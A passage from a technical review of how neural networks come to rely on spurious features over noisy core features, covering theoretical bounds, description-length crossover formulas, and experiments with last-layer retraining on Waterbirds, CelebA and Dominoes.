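A network with ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero, has two such eigenfunctions, and the mix of the two can change. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the availabilities of the features, and let $\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_2$ be the derivatives that measure the network's sensitivity to each. The sensitivities are equal up to the eighth derivative and first differ at the ninth:

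$$|\zeta_1| - |\zeta_2| = \frac{5670\,(a_1a_2\mu_1\mu_2)^8}{(a_1^2\mu_1^2 + a_2^2\mu_2^2)^9}\,\big(a_1^2\mu_1^2 - a_2^2\mu_2^2\big).$$

The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product $a\mu$. When the features are equally predictive, the more available one always has the larger product. With $\mu$ interpreted as before, the network becomes more sensitive to a feature with 85% predictivity than to one with 90% once the first is about 1.24 times as available. But the formula isn't useful for estimating the size of the bias, and a difference that first appears in the ninth derivative has hardly any effect when the change in availability is small.

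The proof also approximates the ReLU kernel by a simpler one and assumes that the noise is close to zero. The second assumption makes the theorem hard to apply to the question of core noise. If the noise has variance $s$, predictivity is $\Phi(\mu/\sqrt{s})$, which approaches 100% for both features as $s$ shrinks. Both features are therefore nearly perfectly predictive in the theorem's setting, and $\mu$ measures how far apart the classes are.

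The assumption also changes the meaning of the linear result. In the theorem, the linear network's output is proportional to $a_1^2\mu_1z_1 + a_2^2\mu_2z_2$, so amplifying a feature tenfold multiplies its influence by a hundred. If reliance means how far the output moves when a feature changes, the network is strongly biased toward the available feature. It counts as unbiased in the theorem because the theorem uses a different measure of reliance. Least squares better explains the near-absence of bias in the linear experiments, and its solution is unaffected by scale only because the data are noisy.

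Lim and colleagues also object to the small-noise assumption, because examples in real datasets are widely scattered around their group's centre. Their analysis of linear networks allows for this scatter and covers the speed of learning. In the cluster model described earlier, the eigenvalue for a cluster with share $\pi$ of the data is $v + \pi$, where $v$ is the average variance within clusters. The remaining error in the corresponding direction shrinks exponentially at a rate proportional to the eigenvalue.

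With no variance, a network learns a cluster with 45% of the data nine times as fast as one with 5%. With $v = 0.1$, it learns the larger cluster only 3.7 times as fast. So variance narrows the difference in speed, but it also gives the larger cluster more weight in the final classifier.

They also propose a measure of availability for real networks. If $K$ is the matrix of kernel values between training images and $g$ is a vector of labels, it is

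$$A(K, g) = \frac{g^\top K g}{\|g\|^2\,\|K\|_F},$$

where $\|K\|_F$ is the overall size of the matrix. The value is high when the labels line up with the patterns that the network learns fastest. In a pre-trained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and CelebA, labels based on the shortcut had higher availability than the true labels. Lim and colleagues chose the shortcut labels by looking at what the trained networks had predicted, so it's no surprise that the networks' predictions matched them. The higher availability is the informative part. In a digit dataset with a small patch in the corner as the shortcut, availability also increased with the size of the patch, much like the effect of the larger circle. The measure may miss a shortcut when a stronger one is present.

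### Noise and the order of learning

Noise can also affect which feature a network learns first. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, analyse a two-layer network trained by gradient descent on examples of the form

$$x = v_c + v_s + \xi,$$

where $v_c$ is the core feature of the class, $v_s$ is a spurious feature and $\xi$ is Gaussian noise. The features are perpendicular vectors. The noise-to-signal ratio of a feature is $R = \sigma/\|v\|$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in its direction. (The paper calls $\sigma$ a variance, but the proof uses it as a standard deviation.) A feature with a lower ratio counts as simpler.

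At the very start of training, the noise hardly matters. If the classes are balanced and the spurious feature agrees with the label with probability $p$, the contributions of the two features to the output grow in proportion to

$$\|v_c\|^2 \quad\text{and}\quad (2p-1)\,\|v_s\|^2.$$

The factor $2p-1$ also sets the early growth of the spurious weight in the four-point dataset. Since this factor is less than 1, the spurious feature can contribute more than the core feature at this stage only if it is larger. With $p = 0.95$ and a spurious vector twice as long as the core one, the spurious contribution grows 3.6 times as fast as the core contribution.

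The noise enters a little later, when the network has become the best linear model it can be and is about to learn more complicated functions. At that point, the theorem bounds the core feature's contribution on majority examples:

$$|f(v_c)| \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,\frac{R_s}{R_c} + \text{small terms}.$$

The small terms vanish as the training set and the input dimension grow. If $R_s$ is much smaller than both $R_c$ and 1, the spurious feature determines almost all of the output. The main assumptions are these:

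- The classes are balanced, and the minority groups' share of the data shrinks towards zero as the training set grows.
- The number of examples and the width of the network both grow faster than the input dimension $d$.
- The inputs have nearly equal lengths and are nearly perpendicular to each other.
- The network stays close to a linear model when its input is a core or spurious vector on its own. Earlier work had proved this only for training examples, so Yang and colleagues assume it and check it on coloured digits.

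The proof starts with a model that uses only the spurious feature. This model fits every majority example up to the noise in that feature, so its loss is $R_s^2$, and the best linear model's loss is at most this. A core contribution of $f(v_c)$ adds at least $f(v_c)^2R_c^2/2$ to the loss, because it adds core noise to the output. The best model must therefore satisfy $f(v_c)^2R_c^2/2 \le R_s^2$, which gives the bound.

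The bound is loose. Solving the linear problem exactly for majority examples gives a ratio of core to spurious contribution of $R_s^2/R_c^2$. With $R_c = 1$ and $R_s = 0.1$, the bound allows a core contribution of 0.14, but the exact value is about 0.01. The best predictor for two Gaussian features weights them by inverse variance in the same way. The theorem thus describes a network that combines noisy features well but has almost no minority examples from which to learn that one of them can mislead.

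### A more predictive core feature can still lose

Yang and colleagues point out that the spurious feature can dominate even when the core feature is more predictive. This can happen when both features are quite reliable, unlike in the last example, where a core feature with $R_c = 1$ is right only 76% of the time. In the simplified Waterbirds model with $\sigma = 0.35$ and $p = 0.99$, the core feature alone is right 99.8% of the time and the spurious attribute 99%. Minimising the squared loss with a linear model nevertheless gives a weight of about 0.24 on the core feature and 0.74 on the spurious attribute. The resulting classifier gets practically every minority example wrong, while the Bayes-optimal rule gets only about 2% wrong.

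This happens because squared loss penalises any distance from the target, including harmless variation. A core value of 1.4 is on the correct side by a wide margin, but a model that relies on it overshoots the target of 1. The spurious attribute has no such variation, so relying on it lowers the loss on 99% of the examples but produces a large loss on the other 1%. Noise in the core feature can therefore remove most of that feature's weight even when it causes almost no classification errors.

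The result depends on how the core noise compares with the share of minority examples. If $\sigma$ falls to 0.14 in the same example, the weights become 0.67 on the core feature and 0.32 on the spurious attribute, and the classifier gets nearly all minority examples right. This is why the theorem relies so heavily on the assumption of a vanishing minority.

The bound applies only to the early part of training. Yang and colleagues argue, but don't prove, that the reliance then persists because the loss on the majority is close to zero and the network can memorise the few remaining examples. Their experiments support the result for early training. A small image network trained on coloured digits relied almost entirely on colour for the first two passes through the data. On Waterbirds, giving a network early in training only the background hardly changed its output, while giving it only the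 bird changed the output a lot.

Their method, SPARE, uses this early reliance to find minority examples without group labels. It clusters the network's outputs after one or two passes through the training data, then samples the smaller clusters more often. This raised worst-group accuracy from 62.6% to 91.6% on Waterbirds and from 47.7% to 90.3% on CelebA. The gains are evidence that the networks picked up the spurious features early.

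### Complex core features

A core feature can also be hard to learn because of the calculation it requires. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) study this with core features that determine the label exactly. Each input is a string of $+1$s and $-1$s. One kind of feature is a parity, the product of several chosen entries in the string, which becomes harder to learn as the number of entries grows. In a typical experiment, the core feature is a product of ten entries, and the spurious feature is a product of four others that agrees with the label 90% of the time.

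Networks learned the core feature more slowly when the spurious feature was simpler or more strongly correlated with the label. Qiu and colleagues give a formula for the delay. Once part of the network has learned to use the spurious feature as well as possible, it assigns probability $p$ to the correct label on majority examples and $1-p$ on minority examples. With the log loss, the gradient from an example is proportional to the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. On average this is

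$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p),$$

compared with $\tfrac12$ at the start. The core feature's gradient is therefore $4p(1-p)$ times what it would be without the correlation, or 36% when $p = 0.9$ and 4% when $p = 0.99$. With an unlimited supply of new examples, the networks still learned the core feature perfectly in the end, even at $p = 0.99$. On limited datasets, the slower learning came with worse results.

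The same analysis suggests that a modest increase in a core feature's complexity delays learning it more than a large amount of noise does. At the start of training in this model, the signal for learning a parity is proportional to its predictivity minus one half, so lowering a core feature's predictivity from 100% to 75% would halve its signal. Adding one more input to the parity divides the signal by roughly the square root of the number of inputs, or about 10 if there are 100.

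*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves a stronger result for the simplest parity, exclusive-or (XOR). The label is $-x_1x_2$, with no noise, and the spurious feature is a single input $x_3$ that usually equals the label. Neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ is correlated with the label on its own, so a linear function can't use them. Early in training, when the network is nearly linear, the XOR feature is therefore no more useful to it than noise, even though it predicts the label perfectly.

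They follow a two-layer ReLU network as it trains by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), with a fresh batch of examples at each step. The weight on $x_3$ soon starts to grow exponentially. The XOR weights can grow exponentially too, but from a base smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. Once the network classifies the majority confidently, those examples contribute almost no gradient, and the XOR weights nearly stop growing. After as many steps as the network would need to learn XOR without the spurious feature, its accuracy is close to 100% on the majority and close to zero on the minority.

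The proof requires the minority share to be much smaller than $1/\log d$. With a larger, constant share, the minority examples eventually push the spurious weight back down. In simulations with 100 inputs and a large enough minority, some neurons began to learn XOR after about 500 steps, while others kept the spurious feature. A simplified calculation for one neuron gives the rate at which the XOR weight grows after the spurious weight has settled:

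$$2p(1-p)\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The rate is 0.40 when the minority makes up 10% of the data, 0.09 when it makes up 1% and 0.014 when it makes up 0.1%. In practice, training may stop long before a rare minority corrects the network.

Networks don't always learn spurious features first. Qiu and colleagues also tested "staircase" features, which a network can learn piece by piece, starting with a single input and adding one more at each step. With these, networks learned parts of the core and spurious features at the same time, and the early outputs no longer separated the groups cleanly. Methods that identify minority examples early in training, including SPARE, did so poorly, and upsampling the examples they selected didn't improve worst-group accuracy. Qiu and colleagues suspect that such methods do well on the usual benchmarks because the spurious features there are much simpler than the core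 ones.

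## When more training data helps and when it hurts

Qiu and colleagues' networks learned a complex core feature perfectly from an unlimited supply of new examples, but did worse on limited datasets. The size of the training set can therefore determine which feature a network relies on. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose a formula for the size at which a network switches from one feature to another. By their account, more data can also move a network away from the core feature, and noise in the core feature makes this happen with less data.

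### Counting bits

Suppose a sender wants to tell a receiver the labels of $N$ images that both already have. The sender could list the labels, which takes one bit each if the two classes are equally common. Or the sender could first describe a model that predicts labels from images, then send only what the receiver needs to correct its predictions. With the best code, a label to which the model assigns probability $q$ takes $-\log_2 q$ bits, which is its log loss in bits. A label assigned a probability of 99% takes about 0.01 bits, and one assigned 1% takes about 6.6 bits.

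The total for a model $p$ is

$$L(p) + N\,c(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the model and $c(p)$ is the average number of bits per label. Choosing the model with the smallest total is known as the minimum description length principle, a formal version of Occam's razor. Marty and colleagues' hypothesis is that a trained network behaves roughly like the model this principle would select.

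Only the second term grows with $N$. Take a simple model $A$ and a more complex model $B$ that needs fewer bits per label. Their totals are equal when $L_A + Nc_A = L_B + Nc_B$, which gives

$$N^* = \frac{L_B - L_A}{c_A - c_B}.$$

The simple model has the smaller total below $N^*$, and the complex model has the smaller total above it. If $B$ saves nothing per label, its total is never the smaller one.

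### How core noise delays the switch

The costs in the following example are invented. A classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The background indicates the right class for 80% of the images, and a model that uses it takes 50 bits to describe. A model that uses the bird's shape takes 500 bits. Using the background leaves a cost of 0.72 bits per label. If shape always indicates the right class, using it leaves no cost, so the switch comes at $450/0.72 \approx 623$ images. (Below about 180 images, neither model is worth describing, because listing the labels is cheaper.)

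Now let the shape indicate the wrong class for some fraction of the images, chosen at random.

| Shape wrong | Bits per label, using shape | Bits saved per label, compared with background | Switch to shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.72 | 623 images |
| 5% | 0.29 | 0.44 | 1,033 images |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.25 | 1,779 images |
| 15% | 0.61 | 0.11 | 4,015 images |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0 | never |

Going from 10% to 15% lowers the core feature's predictivity by only five points but more than doubles the data needed, because the formula divides by a difference that shrinks toward zero.

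### A window of dataset sizes

This example fits the first of two scenarios that Marty and colleagues describe. The core feature is complex but predicts the label best, so the learner relies on it more as training data increases.

In the second scenario, the core feature is fairly simple but noisy, and a more complex cue predicts the label better in the training environments. Suppose the bird photographs come from many nature reserves, each with its own fences and signs. A classifier that memorised which birds live in which reserve might be more accurate than one that relies on the half-hidden bird. Training favours memorising only when there are enough images to justify the added complexity, and the resulting classifier will fail in reserves that weren't in its training data.

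If a task has both a simple spurious feature and a complex cue of this kind, a model that uses only the core feature is the cheapest between two dataset sizes:

$$N_{\min} = \frac{L_{\text{core}} - L_{\text{spu}}}{c_{\text{spu}} - c_{\text{core}}}, \qquad N_{\max} = \frac{L_{\text{cue}} - L_{\text{core}}}{c_{\text{core}} - c_{\text{cue}}}.$$

Core noise raises $c_{\text{core}}$, which makes the first denominator smaller and the second one larger. So it narrows the window from both ends.

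In the invented example, suppose that memorising the reserves takes 2,000 bits and lets the learner predict every label. With a perfectly reliable shape, the window has no upper end. With 5% noise, it runs from 1,033 to 5,237 images, and with 10% noise, from 1,779 to 3,198. Above about 13% noise there is no window, and the learner switches directly from using the background to memorising the reserves at about 2,700 images.

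Marty and colleagues suggest that limiting the training data could therefore protect a classifier from complex spurious cues. This would mean training on a smaller random sample, unlike subsampling to balance the groups. It would be hard to do deliberately, because a developer would need test data in which the core and spurious features predict different labels to find out whether the window exists and where it is.

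### Estimating the cost of a model

Writing out a network's weights, the obvious way to describe it, can take far more bits than listing the labels it was trained on. Blier and Ollivier (2018) point out in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* that a million weights at 32 bits each take 32 million bits, about 200 times what it takes to list the labels of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

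Prequential coding gave much better results. The sender and receiver agree in advance on a network and a training procedure. The sender transmits the first few labels in full, both sides train the network on them, and the sender uses the trained network to encode the next block of labels. Both sides then retrain on all the labels sent so far and repeat. The receiver ends up with the same trained network as the sender without being sent any weights. Sending the labels for the 60,000 MNIST training digits this way took about 4,100 bits, or 2% of the bits needed to list them directly.

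Marty and colleagues estimate $L$ as the extra bits this procedure uses on early labels because the network has not finished learning. If a network's loss is 1 bit on each of the first 100 images and 0.2 bits on each later image, the estimate is $100 \times 0.8 = 80$ bits. By this measure, a simple model is one that a network can learn from few examples. $L$ is therefore closely related to availability, and it depends on the network and its training as well as on the feature.

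Counting the excess as the model's description length was originally a heuristic. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) then proved, in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, that a closely related excess is, on average, an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights. The proof covers networks that fit nearly all of their training labels. A network that uses only a noisy core feature can fit that many labels only by memorising the examples where the feature and the label disagree, so it's unclear how far the proof applies to such networks.

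Treating $L$ as fixed is also an idealisation. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) construct a code in which the number of bits needed to describe the model grows like $\lambda\log N$, where $\lambda$ measures the model's complexity. More data makes it worthwhile to specify the weights more finely, and each doubling of the dataset adds roughly $\lambda$ bits. This grows far more slowly than the number of bits needed for the labels, so it delays a switch without preventing it. Marty and colleagues allow for some of this by giving each feature a series of models. For digits, the series runs from a few crude shapes to the full variety of handwriting. They predict a switch when the best model in one feature's series gives a shorter total code than every model in the other's.

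### Digits, colours and watermarks

To test the theory, Marty and colleagues extended the design of Colored MNIST, using a larger set of 280,000 handwritten digits. Each image is labelled by whether its digit is at least 5, and they could flip any share of the labels at random. Each image belongs to one of two environments with opposite colour codes, so red marks the higher digits in one and the lower digits in the other. They could also add a watermark, a random pattern of 32 black and white pixels down the right-hand edge, drawn from a separate bank of patterns for each environment.

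In the main example of the first scenario, one environment supplied 75% of the images, so colour predicted 75% of the labels. No labels were flipped, and the images had no watermarks. In the second scenario, the two environments were equally common, so colour alone did not help predict the label. Neither did the watermark alone, which revealed only the environment. Together, colour and watermark determined the label exactly, while the digit predicted only 85% of the labels correctly. A network had to memorise 100 patterns to use this combination of colour and watermark.

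They estimated $L$ for each feature by training networks on data with all the other features shuffled. They then used the theory to predict the dataset size at which networks would switch from relying mainly on one feature to relying mainly on the other. To test the prediction, they trained small networks with two hidden layers by ERM on samples of many sizes. They measured reliance on a feature by shuffling it across the test images and recording how much accuracy fell. The observed switch was the training set size at which shuffling one feature began to lower accuracy more than shuffling the other.

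In the first scenario, the networks needed less data before switching to the digit when the colour was noisier. In the second, they switched away from the digit at a smaller dataset size when a larger share of labels was flipped, and at a larger size when there were more watermark patterns. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed dataset sizes at which the networks switched had a correlation of 0.976.

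The experiments with flipped labels are direct evidence that core noise makes additional data more harmful. They don't test the other half of the argument, that core noise delays the switch towards the core feature, because the first scenario varied the noise in the colour instead. The overall correlation pools the two scenarios, so it could be high even if the predictions within each were less accurate. The networks were also very small, because each point on a learning curve requires training a new one from scratch.

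### Models that use both features

Marty and colleagues acknowledge that their theory is limited because its candidate models share no features. The theory therefore predicts that a learner drops one feature completely when it takes up another. But the networks they trained switched gradually, and they suggest that a model using both features may do best around the switch.

This limitation matters most when the core feature is noisy. Take the invented example with 10% core noise, and suppose that the errors of shape and background are independent given the label. A model that uses both needs only 0.36 bits per label, compared with 0.47 for shape alone. If it takes 550 bits to describe, the sum of the two separate costs, it becomes cheaper than the background model at about 1,400 images, before the shape model does. Shape alone is then never the cheapest option, and the window calculated for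 10% noise disappears. (As in the earlier case of two binary features, the background changes only the combined model's confidence, not the class it predicts.)

More generally, suppose that adding the spurious attribute $a$ to a core model takes $L_a$ extra bits. The saving per label is at most the conditional mutual information, now in bits, so adding $a$ pays once

$$N > \frac{L_a}{I(y; a \mid x_{\text{core}})}.$$

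This is a finite-data version of the argument about the best predictor. The less information the spurious feature adds to the core one, the more data is needed before the spurious feature is worth describing. So when the core features are noisy, a purely core-based model can be preferred at some dataset sizes only if the spurious features require long descriptions or add very little information.

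### Data from a new source

The formula assumes that extra examples come from the same mixture of environments as the earlier ones. Examples from a new source change each feature's loss per label as well as $N$. Adding a second environment with the opposite colour code makes colour a worse predictor, which favours the digit. It also makes the watermark useful for a network to learn, which it would not have been with only one environment.

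Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *When More is Less* that adding data from another hospital could make a model worse, even when the new data made the training set more similar to the test data. They attribute this to spurious correlations that the new data introduced. For example, if a disease is more common at one hospital, anything in a scan that identifies the hospital helps predict the diagnosis. Balancing the combined dataset only sometimes solved the problem.

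### Longer training and perfect correlation

Training longer can have an effect similar to adding data. Li and colleagues observed that networks trained on Colored MNIST learned colour quickly, while the digit became dominant only later in training.

Xu, Zeng and Paisley (2026), in *Intervention, Not Shared Latents*, studied when a model that generates sound for a video relies on how things look instead of on what happens. They jointly varied the length of training and the strength of the correlation between appearance and event. Their simplest simulation has eight events and eight appearances, and a short vector stands in for the video. The sound depends on the event and its distance, never on the appearance. In training, the appearance matches the event with a set probability and is otherwise random. The table gives the mean squared error when the appearance is always random, which shows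 how much the network relies on appearance. An error of about 0.001 means practically no reliance.

| Training steps | Correlation 0.80 | Correlation 0.95 | Correlation 0.99 | Correlation 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.0033 | 0.0099 | 0.0519 | 0.1046 |
| 1,500 | 0.0018 | 0.0028 | 0.0216 | 0.1131 |
| 6,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0012 | 0.0015 | 0.1320 |

When the correlation between the shortcut and the label was 0.95 or lower, more training removed the classifier's reliance on the shortcut. It also did so at 0.99, where the shortcut and label disagreed in fewer than one in a hundred training examples, but more slowly. At a correlation of exactly 1, more training increased the reliance.

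Xu and colleagues prove that when the correlation is perfect, no amount of data from the training distribution can separate a model that uses the event from one that uses its appearance. If each event always has its own appearance, the two models make identical predictions on every training example and so have the same training error. In the crossover formula, $c_A - c_B$ is zero because the spurious feature is perfect, whereas in the invented example the core feature lost its advantage because it was noisy.

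This experiment measures its budget in training steps, so it doesn't directly test Marty and colleagues' prediction about dataset size. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR model, every step uses new examples, so more steps also mean more data. When the minority share was large enough, their network eventually began to learn XOR but kept the spurious feature too, unlike the idealised learner, which replaces one feature with another.

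When the correlation was perfect, larger networks didn't help either. Xu and colleagues increased the number of parameters from 2,700 to 1.1 million, and the error rose from 0.173 to 0.184. Making the event easier to read by strengthening its signal twentyfold reduced the error from 0.263 to 0.003, even though the event and the appearance still predicted the label equally well in the training data.

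## Whether the core feature survives in the learned representation

A network whose predictions follow the background may still contain detailed information about the bird. An image network's earlier layers turn a picture into a list of numbers, called its representation, and the last layer scores each class using a weighted sum of those numbers. The earlier layers may have discarded the information about the bird, or they may have kept it and the last layer gives it too little weight. The second fault takes much less computation to fix, because only the last layer needs retraining.

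### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that a network's reliance on spurious features usually comes from its last layer. Their method, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), trains a network with ERM, then replaces the last layer with a new one fit by logistic regression on a small set of held-out images in which every group is equally common.

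DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. Group DRO, which trains the whole network to reduce the loss of the worst group and needs a group label for every training image, scored 91.4% and 88.9%. But DFR lowered average accuracy by about four points on both datasets.

Kirichenko and colleagues also looked for the core feature more directly, by testing networks on birds against a plain grey background. A network trained on Waterbirds with the usual 95% correlation had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% on the grey ones. A network trained without any minority images scored 38.4% and 94%. Training on grey backgrounds gave 95.5%, so the spurious correlation had done little damage to the bird features. However, all these networks started from ImageNet weights, and some of their bird features may come from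 that pretraining.

Networks without that head start also represented the core feature well on a dataset called Dominoes. Each image stacks two pictures, a handwritten 0 or 1 as the spurious feature and a harder picture that determines the label. When the digit matched the label in every training image, worst-group accuracy was 0%. Logistic regression on the representation could still recover the core feature with high accuracy if it was another digit or an item of clothing. If it was a car or a truck, logistic regression recovered it well only when the correlation between the spurious digit and the label was 99% or lower.

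Kirichenko and colleagues concluded that ERM learns good enough features but weights them badly. In one of their experiments, though, retraining only the last layer had a limited effect. An ImageNet network classified images by shape rather than texture in 21% of cases where the two conflicted. Retraining its last layer on images with scrambled textures raised this to 34%, while training a whole network on those images gave 81%.

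### Damage in the earlier layers

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, varied the group balance of the training set and the retraining set separately. Retraining clearly helped only when the retraining set was better balanced than the training set. The retrained network then performed about as well as one trained by ERM on data with that better balance, so on these benchmarks, learning from unbalanced data did little harm to the representation.

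Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, found more damage to the learned representation. They trained networks on clean data, where the spurious feature was uninformative, and on skewed data, where it nearly always matched the label. They also trained hybrids, with some layers learning from clean data and the rest from skewed data. On Waterbirds, a ResNet-18 had an error of 2.1% on clean test images after clean training and 18.2% after skewed training. When only the last layer learned from clean data, about a third of that gap remained, for an error of roughly 7.4%.

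In the opposite hybrid, the earlier layers learned from clean data and only the last layer from skewed data, and the error was barely above 2.1%. The last layer goes wrong because the earlier layers make the background so easy to use, so it is hard to attribute the error to either part alone.

A network can also lose the core feature when there is no core noise. In *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, Du (2023) combined digits with pictures from four classes, so that each digit appeared with only two of the classes in training. On a test set with all combinations, accuracy was 49.2%. Retraining the last layer raised it to 68.1%, still well below the 87.8% for a network trained on the pictures alone. Even before retraining, the network could tell vehicles from animals 97% of the time. It seems to have kept the broad category but lost some of the detail that separates a car from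 a truck.

*Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Training the earlier layers with spectral decoupling, one of the margin-control losses, improved DFR's results, so the quality of the representation must have been limiting them.

The new last layer also has biases. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows that a max-margin last layer favours directions in which the representation varies a lot. Whitening counters this by transforming the representation so that its features are uncorrelated and all have variance 1. It improved robustness on standard benchmarks, including when combined with DFR.

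Whitening removes the advantage a spurious feature gets from its size, but not the advantage it gets from core noise. Holstege and colleagues analyse a Gaussian model in which the core feature and the reading of the spurious attribute have the same noise variance $\sigma^2$. By their formulas, the ratio of the spurious to the core contribution after whitening is

$$\frac{\rho\,\sigma^2}{1+\sigma^2-\rho^2}, \qquad \rho = 2p-1,$$

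however large the spurious feature was. With $p = 0.9$ this is about 0.02 when $\sigma = 0.1$ and 0.59 when $\sigma = 1$.

### When one learned feature mixes core and spurious inputs

Ye and colleagues study how core noise affects the learned representation. They find that last-layer retraining works well when the core noise is much smaller than the spurious noise, but can fail when it is larger.

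In the simplest version of their model, the core and spurious inputs are single numbers. During training,

$$y = x_{\text{core}} + \varepsilon_{\text{core}}, \qquad x_{\text{spu}} = y + \varepsilon_{\text{spu}},$$

where the two noise terms are independent, with variances $\eta_{\text{core}}^2$ and $\eta_{\text{spu}}^2$. In deployment the correlation is gone and $x_{\text{spu}}$ is just $\varepsilon_{\text{spu}}$. The model is a two-layer linear network with output $xWb$. The matrix $W$ combines the inputs into a small number of learned features, and the vector $b$ is the last layer. Ye and colleagues train both layers on unlimited data with the squared loss, then replace $b$ with the best choice for deployment.

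Suppose the trained network puts weight $s$ on the spurious input and $1-s$ on the core input. Its error is then $(1-s)\varepsilon_{\text{core}} - s\,\varepsilon_{\text{spu}}$, with variance

$$(1-s)^2\eta_{\text{core}}^2 + s^2\eta_{\text{spu}}^2.$$

This is smallest when the core input's share of the weight is

$$\alpha = \frac{\eta_{\text{spu}}^2}{\eta_{\text{core}}^2 + \eta_{\text{spu}}^2},$$

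the same trade-off as in the regression example of Arjovsky and colleagues. Both inputs get some weight, which is why the core feature survives at all when an easier one is available.

If the network has only one learned feature, that feature is $\alpha x_{\text{core}} + (1-\alpha)x_{\text{spu}}$, and a new last layer can only rescale it. Getting the core input back to full strength means multiplying by $1/\alpha$. That also multiplies the spurious part, which is now pure noise, and adds an error of

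$$\left(\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\right)^2\eta_{\text{spu}}^2 = \frac{\eta_{\text{core}}^4}{\eta_{\text{spu}}^2}$$

to the unavoidable $\eta_{\text{core}}^2$.

If the core variance is 0.1 and the spurious variance is 0.4, the core share is 0.8, so the new last layer multiplies by 1.25 and the total error is 0.125, compared with a best possible 0.1. If the two variances are swapped, the core share drops to 0.2, the multiplier is 5 and the total error is 2.0, compared with a best possible 0.4. A smaller multiplier can reduce this error by giving the core input less than its full weight. If $x_{\text{core}}$ has variance 1, the best multiplier is about 1.9, which restores only 38% of the core input's proper weight and leaves an error of about 1.02, still 2.5 times the optimum.

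The general theorems cover vectors of inputs and several learned features. When $\eta_{\text{core}} < \eta_{\text{spu}}$, the deployment error after retraining is at most

$$\left(1 + \frac{\eta_{\text{core}}^2}{\eta_{\text{spu}}^2}\right) \times \text{the best possible error},$$

plus a term that shrinks in proportion to $1/t$ with training time $t$. So in the long run, it is never more than twice the optimum. When $\eta_{\text{core}} > \eta_{\text{spu}}$, the ratio to the best possible error eventually reaches at least

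$$1 + \frac{\eta_{\text{core}}^2}{2\eta_{\text{spu}}^2}\,\min(1, c),$$

where $c$ depends on the inputs and is smaller when the learned features carry little of the core input. Ye and colleagues read this as saying that the error can be $\eta_{\text{core}}^2/\eta_{\text{spu}}^2$ times the optimum. That overstates it somewhat, because a new last layer can always ignore the learned features and predict the average. In the second example, this would give an error of 1.4, or 3.5 times the optimum, however small the spurious noise became.

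The lower bound also depends on a narrow representation, because with as many independent learned features as inputs, the last layer could undo any mixture. Real networks may fall between these two cases. In their tasks with perfectly reliable core features, Qiu and colleagues found largely separate groups of neurons for the core and spurious features, and retraining the last layer on balanced data shifted weight away from the spurious group. The neurons in LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR network began to split into similar groups when the minority was large enough. Retraining should work well on such a network, since it can reduce the weight on one group without changing the weight on the other. But it can't recover a core feature that the network has barely learned, which was the case in the XOR model when the minority was very small.

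### The experiments with flipped labels

To test the theory, Ye and colleagues created core noise by flipping labels. They took a network pretrained on ImageNet and a copy trained further with ERM on the spurious data, retrained the last layer of each, and measured accuracy. The difference in accuracy shows whether ERM improved or damaged the representation. The retraining labels were also noisy, but the test labels were correct.

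Their version of Dominoes uses cars and trucks as the core feature and the digits 0 and 1 as the spurious one. They flipped 0%, 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of the labels in each source, then joined pictures whose labels matched after the flips. This gives 25 combinations of core and spurious noise. When core noise was lower than spurious noise, ERM improved accuracy by 6.7 points. The gain shrank as core noise rose or spurious noise fell, and eventually became a loss of up to 12 points.

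On Waterbirds they kept the spurious noise at 5% and raised the core noise from 0% to 10%. At 0%, ERM improved accuracy on the worse group by 1.8 points, and at 10% it reduced it by 5.5 points. Training was already harmful at 6%, just above the spurious noise. (The groups here depend only on the background, because noisy labels can't define groups properly, so the accuracies aren't comparable with the usual four-group figures.)

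ERM must have caused this loss by changing the earlier layers. The noisy retraining labels can't explain it, because the untouched ImageNet features went through the same retraining and stayed at about 93% at every noise level.

The Waterbirds test is harsher than its noise levels suggest, though, because of how Ye and colleagues flipped the labels. Flipping 10% of the labels at random would have raised the spurious noise from 5% to 14%. To hold it at 5%, they flipped equal numbers of labels among birds on matching and mismatched backgrounds. Only 5% of the birds are on mismatched backgrounds, so 6% core noise means flipping 60% of those labels, and 10% core noise means flipping all of them. At 10%, the training set has no correctly labelled minority examples. Every landbird on water is labelled "waterbird", for example, and whenever bird and background conflict, the label matches the background.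 Dominoes is the cleaner test because its labels were flipped independently. With 10% core noise and 5% spurious noise, when the digit and the core feature conflict, the label matches the digit about 68% of the time.

The CelebA results fit the theory less well. Ye and colleagues removed most of the dark-haired women so that gender disagreed with hair colour in only about 6% of the images. The gain from ERM fell from 2.5 points with no core noise to 0.5 points with 10% core noise, but it never became negative, even when the core noise exceeded the spurious noise. The point where the two noise levels cross therefore isn't a general threshold for harm. These results don't contradict the theorems, which compare retraining with the best possible error rather than with pre-trained features.

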